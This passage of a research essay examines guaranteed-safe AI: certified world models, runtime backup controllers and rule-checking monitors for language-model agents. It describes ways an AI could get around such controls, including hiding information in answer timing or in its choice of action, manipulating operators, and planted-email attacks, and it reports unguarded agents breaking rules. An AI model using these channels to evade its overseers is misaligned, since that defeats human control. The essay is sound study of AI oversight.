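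Recent tools learn the intervals from data. *DARSY* (2026) builds a finite model from a simulator's output and returns a policy with a certified lower bound on its probability of success. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues assume that the noise in each variable is independent, so they can estimate each variable's next value separately. With four variables divided into 20 bands each, this requires 80 intervals for each state and action instead of 160,000.

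On five test systems, the largest of which was a robot with four variables, this method used up to 23 times less memory than an earlier one and raised the certified probability of success by up to 25 percentage points. The guarantees hold at a chosen level of statistical confidence, because the intervals come from samples. Nazeri and colleagues note that a compact description of the transitions doesn't guarantee a compact value function or tractable planning. The model still has a joint state for every combination of bands, so a V that lists every joint state grows exponentially with the number of variables.

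### People and other parts that resist modelling

Nondeterminism suits the residents' total demand for water, because usage averages out across thousands of households and the pipes limit the flow. Ammann considers it less suitable where the outcome depends on individuals whose actions don't average out.

A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anybody could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another commenter suggested assuming that messages below some total number of bits can't manipulate people, and limiting the AI to that total. The limit would be very easy to check, but nobody knows the right number, and the AI might leak extra bits through the timing of its answers. If the engineers instead assume that a manipulated operator could do anything the control room permits, the model is sound, but its worst case probably includes shutting down every pump.

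A coarse model can also be useful without being sound. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind whose simulation represents the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs. The simplification works well enough for the robot to play matches against people, but it has no certified error bound, and good performance is weak evidence that a model covers the worst case.

### Models with cheap exact answers

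Merging gives up accuracy. Some kinds of model need no such sacrifice, because their structure makes exact calculation easy. Treewidth measures how far a network of dependencies is from being a tree. A program can calculate a probability by removing one variable at a time and keeping a table for the variables linked to it. With n variables that each take k values, and treewidth w, the work is roughly

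n × k^(w+1)

If forty pumps stand in a line and each pump's condition depends only on its neighbour's, the treewidth is 1. The calculation takes about 360 multiplications, even though the pumps have 12 billion billion joint states.

The tables grow much larger if each pump's condition also depends on the previous hour. A program that works hour by hour then needs a table for all forty pumps, and one that works pump by pump needs a table for a pump's whole day, with up to 3²⁴ (282 billion) rows. A shared repair crew adds to the difficulty because its choices link every pump to every other. Nondeterminism also makes checking harder. Finding the worst fixed pattern of demand is like finding the most probable values of some variables while summing over the rest, a type of problem that James Park and Adnan Darwiche proved in 2004 remains NP-hard even if the links form no loops.

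Probabilistic circuits are formulas made of weighted sums and products, similar to the circuits used for certified counting. Parts joined by a product share no variables, and parts joined by a sum describe the same ones. A program can then calculate the probability of any combination of conditions in one pass. Suppose each pump is out of order with probability 0.1 on stormy days and 0.01 otherwise, and one day in ten is stormy. The probability that pumps 1 and 2 are both out is

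0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.00109

This accounts for the shared weather, and the other 38 pumps drop out of the calculation. Checking takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. However, a circuit describes one fixed distribution, so a new policy generally needs a new circuit. Converting an existing model into a circuit can make it exponentially larger, and the checker would also need a proof that the circuit matches the model.

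In a linear system, each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the current values plus noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, so do all later states, and a program only has to track the variables' averages and how the variables vary together. Suppose the pressure's deviation from normal shrinks to 0.8 times its size every hour, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar is then added. If the pressure starts at normal, its standard deviation never exceeds 0.17 bar. A reading 1 bar below normal is then at least six standard deviations from the average, and the probability of any reading that low in a day of hourly readings is at most about 2.4 in 100 million.

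For a linear model of a grid with 200 variables, a quadratic Lyapunov function is a table of 40,000 numbers. A computer can check it in well under a second, whereas dividing the same space into cells was infeasible. But linear models leave out much of what goes wrong in a crisis. Generators that swing far apart don't behave linearly, and neither does a pump at full speed or a typical neural network. Switches also make checking harder, because forty pumps that can each be on or off give about a trillion linear systems.

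Polynomial dynamics cover more behaviour. To prove that a polynomial is never negative, the prover can write it as a sum of squares:

x² − 4x + 5 = (x − 2)² + 1

The checker only has to multiply out the right-hand side. For a polynomial of degree 4 in 200 variables, the certificate is a table with 20,301 rows and columns. A computer could check it in minutes, but finding it means matching some 70 million coefficients, too many for general-purpose solvers. At degree 8, though, the table would have 70 million rows and columns. Some polynomials are never negative but aren't sums of squares, so the gatekeeper would reject some true claims. Sine functions and most neural controllers would first need polynomial approximations with proven error bounds.

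### Choosing where to apply the method

The remaining choice is which part of the world to model. Dalrymple listed criteria for ARIA's first applications. The field should be "known in principle", with a solid scientific consensus and measurements that aren't too difficult to take. It should also be predictable in principle, so that small differences in starting conditions don't dominate the result. It should offer problems of several sizes, and existing methods should provide a baseline for comparison. Ideally, it should be difficult because "there's just a lot of moving parts".

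These criteria help make the model accurate, but they don't make checking easy, because systems with many components are especially prone to state explosion. The fields Ammann favours, such as electrical grids and supply chains, meet the criteria well. Chatbots don't, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. The criteria are only a guide, since Dalrymple's list of possible areas includes weather prediction, even though weather is chaotic.

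The application teams have published little evidence of how large a model they can handle. ARIA funded nine of them, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team planned to coordinate devices such as electric cars and heat pumps, millions of which will be added to Britain's grid. Another planned to verify AI for business processes with the model checker PRISM. According to ARIA's programme page, a third team, working on drug supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of models. Neither source gives the size of a model or a certificate. ARIA has since dropped the planned second phase for physical applications, but the existing projects will run to their scheduled end.

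Similar projects elsewhere use much larger systems than the four-variable robot, but rely heavily on simulation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) tests a controller on a simulated grid with 59 transmission lines and 37 loads, in runs of at most 200 steps. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026) uses a modified standard test network with 123 connection points and gives probabilistic bounds as evidence that its controller is safe.

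Software is the best fit for modeling because a program's text determines what it does, provided that the compiler and the chip work correctly. Engineers therefore don't need intervals to cover gaps in their knowledge, which is one attraction of ARIA's current focus on cybersecurity. However, a proof about a program may still be long even though the program's meaning is exact, and most certificates about software don't involve probabilities.

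### A coarse test for viruses

Ammann proposes testing viruses by pairing their proteins with human ones, but this model is too coarse to tell a therapy from a disease. Many gene therapies use modified viruses because they enter human cells, so the test would reject these too. To distinguish the two, the model would have to include what happens after entry, such as whether the virus multiplies and how the immune system responds. That would bring in much of the biology that the test was designed to avoid, whereas refining the pump model added only one condition.

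To get around this, Ammann proposes that laboratories stockpile antibodies against each suspicious protein and refuse to make a sequence only if no antibody works against it. This uses a countermeasure in place of a better prediction, but someone would then have to show that the antibodies work.

The test's soundness is also doubtful. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell surface, so a model containing only proteins could miss them. Predictions of how strongly two molecules bind also have errors. To be sound, the test would have to count every uncertain pair as dangerous, and it might then reject most useful sequences. Hatfield-Dodds's doubt that sound models can be tight enough to be useful seems better founded here than for pumps.

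### Whether the tractable fields are the ones that matter

Dickson objects that if nobody can guarantee the safety of DNA machines or drones, guarantees against an AI escaping human control are even less likely. Ammann replies that narrow guarantees can still reduce catastrophic risk. Verified software, hardware, power grids and water supplies would give a hostile person or AI fewer ways to do damage. One workflow could also produce many narrow applications, which together might cover a wide range of uses.

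Coverage matters because defenders have to close every working route into a system. As ARIA points out in its call for cybersecurity projects, an attacker can do great damage through just one. Verifying a town's pump controller removes one target, but it doesn't protect against an AI that persuades the operator to open the valves, or against a new pathogen.

More generally, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the most worrying scenarios assume an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This may be right about accuracy, but it gives little indication of how much computation a proof needs. An attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a safety certificate has to cover everything that might happen.

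The original scheme also depended on the tractable fields being valuable. Dalrymple wanted developers to use advanced AI only inside systems with guarantees, and suggested they might agree if this took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5 per cent of unrestricted AI's potential value. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify, which is still a good question. In the second thesis, Ammann considers timely international agreement on such a scheme less likely and gives priority to society's resilience.

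That makes the infrastructure argument more important, and I think it is sound as far as it goes.

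## Certifying actions one at a time while the system runs

A water network or a power grid needs decisions all day, so the town has to pay for a steady supply of certificates as well as for the first one. It can make each certificate cover a lot or a little:

| What the certificate covers | Checks per year | Time for each check | If the check is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintenance policy in every state | 1 | as long as the town can wait | deployment waits |
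| The policy for one day | 365 | up to a day | the network goes into a safe mode |
| Each hourly maintenance order | 8,760 | under an hour | a backup takes over |
| Each command from a controller that acts 50 times a second | 1.6 billion | under 20 milliseconds | a backup takes over |

The list for twenty pumps might need a 29-hour check, which would be tolerable in the first row but useless in the third. A hostile prover in the last row would get a false claim accepted about once a day at the iSMC experiments' error rate of about one in four million per check.

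The proof includes nothing about the AI except its proposed action, so the AI can be as large and opaque as its developers like. The checker has to confirm that another controller could still take over safely after that action.

### Keeping a way back

The simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, pairs a powerful but unverified controller with a simple, verified backup. A monitor switches to the backup while there is still time for it to keep the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system whose backup is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

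Proving a backup safe in advance is difficult for most nonlinear systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement by checking more at run time. In their design both controllers can be wrong. Every step goes as follows:

1. The main controller, here the AI, proposes one command.
2. A backup planner adds further commands, which should bring the system to a condition in which it can stay.
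3. The checker tests whether this plan is permanently safe. No disturbance that the model allows may ever push the system into a forbidden state, either during the plan or while the system repeats the last command for ever.
4. If the plan passes in time, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails or time runs out, the checker keeps the old one.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list.

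Suppose the AI proposes at 7 a.m. to dismantle pump 2. The planner adds "refit pump 2 at eight, then leave every pump running", and the checker accepts the combined plan. At 8 a.m. the AI proposes to leave pump 2 dismantled and dismantle pump 5 as well. If the planner can't find a safe way to recover from that, or the checker doesn't finish by the deadline, the crew follows the stored plan and refits pump 2.

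The proof of safety is by induction. The system has to start with a permanently safe plan. If the stored plan is permanently safe at one step, the checker can only keep it or replace it with another that it has proved permanently safe. After the system carries out the first command of such a plan, the rest is still permanently safe, whatever the disturbance was. The stored plan is therefore permanently safe at the next step too, and the system never enters a forbidden state. The proof depends on the model and the checker being correct, but not on the AI or the planner. If a check finishes late, the system can safely keep following the old plan, because the checker approved it at an earlier step.

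A checker that rejected everything would be just as safe. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove in a second theorem that the AI keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a safe way back, the planner always finds one, and the checker accepts every safe plan.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that the main controller then has to be verified for only about two steps. This greatly reduces the verification work if the AI is the hardest part to predict. But the checker still has to follow the backup until the system reaches a resting state. If recovery takes six hours, a certificate for a one-hour action has to cover seven hours.

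A fixed list of commands also can't react to events. When Mehmood and colleagues added uncertainty about the speed of some simulated robots, the range of possible positions grew at every step because the plan didn't correct for it. A long recovery can therefore fail the check even if a backup that responded to events would succeed.

### A backup for pumps that fail at random

No plan for the pumps is safe against every possible run of breakdowns. Dalrymple's version for ARIA requires only that the backup be very likely to succeed. The town can meet this requirement using the function V from the finite models if it certifies a simple backup rule in advance.

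In the single-pump example, V is 0 when the pump is working, 0.1 when it is degraded and 1 when it has failed, and c = 0.001. The proof that V bounds the risk uses the inequality only for actions the system takes. During operation, the checker can therefore test one inequality per step, for the current state and the AI's proposed action. If the action fails, the backup acts instead, and the advance certificate has already shown that all the backup's actions pass.

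Suppose the pump is degraded and the AI wants to send the crew elsewhere for an hour. Without the crew, the pump stays degraded with probability 0.95 and fails with probability 0.05. The expected value of V is then

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145

which is above the limit of 0.101, so the checker refuses and the crew services the pump. If the pump is working, the expected value is 0.001 wherever the crew goes, and the AI can send them where it likes. However the AI and the backup share the decisions, the 24-hour bound stays at 0.024.

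The hourly check is now a line of arithmetic. Certifying the backup in every state takes the most computation, but it happens before deployment. State explosion still affects that step, so a system with forty pumps needs a compact V for the backup. That V should be easier to find if the backup is a simple rule than if it is a large neural network.

### Published timings

Mehmood and colleagues tested their architecture on robots that had to cross a circle without colliding. For seven robots, with 28 variables in all, bounding every possible future took 1.5 milliseconds when the sensors were inaccurate and 2 milliseconds when disturbances affected the motion, well within the 300 milliseconds between commands. In a harder test with twelve robots, the checker rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all the robots still reached their targets.

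The other test used simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance table of hundreds of gigabytes, which was designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft and no checker, two planes came within 175 feet of each other. With a checker that required 1,500 feet, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft, with 240 variables in total, also kept their distance.

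The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. In two seconds, one processor could therefore simulate 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, or about 7 seconds for all fifteen. The planes needed almost a minute to reach the centre, so checking all fifteen within two seconds would probably require several processors.

The robots' motion was linear, so it was easy to bound all their possible futures at once. The aircraft model was nonlinear but had no uncertainty, so simulating each plan once was enough. A guaranteed-safe world model would often be both nonlinear and uncertain. In 2021, Mehmood and colleagues called the necessary calculation "currently intractable" for large systems of that kind.

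Dalrymple's thesis also discusses using such a verifier during training. The verifier would have to be differentiable, so that the training program could calculate how a small change in the AI's parameters affects the verifier's result. Dalrymple warns that a verifier that is differentiable, sound and fast enough for real-time use "may not be tractable for nontrivial world-models". Black-box simplex needs only soundness and speed, but the aircraft example shows that even these are hard to combine.

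### Actions with no way back

The architecture needs a state in which the system can safely stay. A car can pull over and a drone can land. Planes can't stop in the air, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest having a group of them fly in non-intersecting circles until people can intervene. Dalrymple and colleagues note that simply switching off the controller of a moving self-driving car would not be safe.

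The backup must also perform acceptably, because the town relies on it whenever a check fails. Checks are most likely to run out of time when many pumps are degraded at once, which is also when a clever AI would help the most. A degraded pump can move to any of three conditions in the next hour and a working pump to only two, so more degraded pumps mean more possible outcomes to check.

This method works poorly for irreversible actions. Once a laboratory has shipped a DNA sequence, no backup controller can recall it. The checker could still approve the shipment if it had a proof that everything that might follow is acceptable, but having a backup controller wouldn't shorten the period that proof must cover.

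### Renewing the proofs

Updating the AI can invalidate a certificate for a whole policy. Per-action checks with a separate backup avoid this problem because the proof doesn't involve the AI, so the town could install a new AI every week without invalidating the proof.

A correction to the world model is more serious, because the backup's certificate and the stored plan both depend on the model. This is a problem because one purpose of a backup is to take over when observations contradict the model. In their sketch of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore give the backup its own world model with weaker assumptions and a smaller core specification. The town could similarly certify its backup for failure rates up to twice the engineers' estimates. Corrections within that range would need no new proof for the backup.

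Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed-safe AI would let developers reuse most of their work across many systems, whereas with testing they have to repeat the full set of tests for each new AI. This is right about the world model, the specification, the checker and the backup's certificate, none of which depends on the AI. It is less convincing for certificates of whole policies, because somebody has to find a new one for each policy. The total work of per-action checking also grows with every action, however many AI systems share the model. A second town could reuse the checker, but it would need a model of its own pumps and pipes.

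Ammann's proposal to prove each solution unique would require more proofs. With twenty pumps, the AI has 21 options each hour, since it can order service for one pump or for none. If it can choose freely among them, its choice can carry about 4.4 bits of hidden information an hour, or 105 bits a day. To rule this out, the prover would have to supply 20 more proofs every hour, each showing that one of the other orders breaks the specification. Even then, the AI's choice to answer or decline could carry up to one bit an hour, whereas a policy certified once and proved unique carries one bit in total. If the AI instead submitted a schedule for the whole day, there would be 21²⁴ possible schedules, about 5 × 10³¹, which is too many for a proof to rule out one by one.

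### Rules for language-model agents

Several research groups now check the actions of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a booking system or an email program. Their checks are fast because they use models far simpler than a world model.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a slow proof with fast checks. The agent first writes a plan as a flow chart of tool calls and conditions. An automatic verifier called Dafny then tries to prove that every path through the chart obeys the rules. For example, the agent must not cancel a booking before confirming that the passenger hasn't taken any of the flights. While the agent works, a monitor checks the log of past calls plus the next proposed call against the same rules, and blocks any violation.

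The three rule sets had 24, 33 and 41 formulas, and people wrote each one in a few hours. In one test on airline tasks, the plans had a median of 8 states, and 65 of 68 passed verification within the permitted number of attempts. Across 207 tasks and four language models, the guarded agents never broke a rule. Without guards, the same models broke at least one rule in 10 to 58 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. A perfect score is almost automatic when a monitor blocks every violation, and it doesn't show that the rules were right. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones.

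The guards had mixed effects on usefulness. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of airline tasks completed rose from 64 to 88 per cent, which He and colleagues attribute to the plan showing a blocked agent what to do next. On a benchmark of work with files and documents, the share fell from 30 to 19 per cent, although the unguarded agent completed only 12 per cent without breaking a rule. The guarded agents cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as the unguarded ones on airline tasks, because every turn of the conversation needed a new plan, but less on the file tasks, which needed only one plan each.

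The checks take very little time. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) reports median delays of 0.04 to 0.6 milliseconds on four benchmarks with 7 to 65 rules, and 99 per cent of checks took at most 1.4 milliseconds. According to *VIGIL* (2026), such checks are tractable because the log of past calls is finite. A rule about the log therefore becomes a formula without "for every" or "there is", and a solver can settle each decision with one query, without exploring possible futures. *PolicyGuard* (2026) instead uses a language model to judge the actions, which added an average of 13 to 45 seconds per task.

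Fixed rules don't suit a general assistant, which should send money when the user asks for a refund but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, therefore have a language model write new rules for each task. The model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so an attacker can't influence it through a planted email. The agents' success rates stayed within a few percentage points of unrestricted agents' rates. Even if an attacker controlled the agent completely, the rules blocked 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on one benchmark and 62 to 85 per cent on another with longer tasks. But nobody proves that the generated rules are right, and because each task needs new ones, the work of getting them right can't be shared across tasks. Tiffany and colleagues leave asking people to confirm irreversible actions to a separate mechanism.

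*Tether* (2026) provides a proof about the rules themselves. Its verifier tries to prove that no permitted sequence of actions, however long, leads to a given bad state, such as secret data reaching the agent. If the rules are faulty, it searches for a permitted sequence that leads to that state.

### How far the rules are from a world model

The states in these models mostly describe the agent's own activity. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists task progress, the agent's memory, its past tool calls, and facts such as whether the user has logged in or the agent has exceeded its budget. A log of maintenance orders would show whether the AI ever took two pumps out of service at once, but not what happened to the water pressure. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that the value of such monitoring depends as much on what the log records as on what the rule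 language can express.

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) comes closer to a world model by including probabilities. It learns a Markov chain, which is a Markov decision process without choices, from recorded runs of an agent. Each state combines a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. At each decision, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold. The calculation took 430 milliseconds on average. Calculating the probabilities for every state in advance cut the delay to under 50 milliseconds for models with up to 32 states.

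The town wants a threshold of 99.99 per cent, but false alarms were already common at much lower ones. In simulated driving, the monitor flagged none of the safe runs at a threshold of 30 per cent, three quarters of them at 50 per cent, and all of them at 70 per cent. On household tasks, stopping the agent whenever its predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90 per cent cut unsafe outcomes from 41 to 2.6 per cent of tasks, but also cut completed tasks from 59 to 10 per cent.

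The learned models are also too imprecise for such a limit. Wang and Wei used 30 recorded runs per scenario, but their own analysis shows that at least 185 are needed to get within ten percentage points of the true probability with 95 per cent confidence. And because the chain describes how the agent tends to behave, updating the agent can make the chain wrong. Black-box simplex avoids this problem.

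Simple rules could still contribute to a real guarantee. The town could prove, in the full pump model, that every maintenance order the rules permit satisfies V's inequality, and that the rules always permit at least one order. The monitor would then only have to check each order against the rules, which takes about a millisecond, and the bound on network failure would hold for any AI the town installs. The proof would be large because it has to cover every permitted order in every state, but the town could check it before deployment instead of within the hour.
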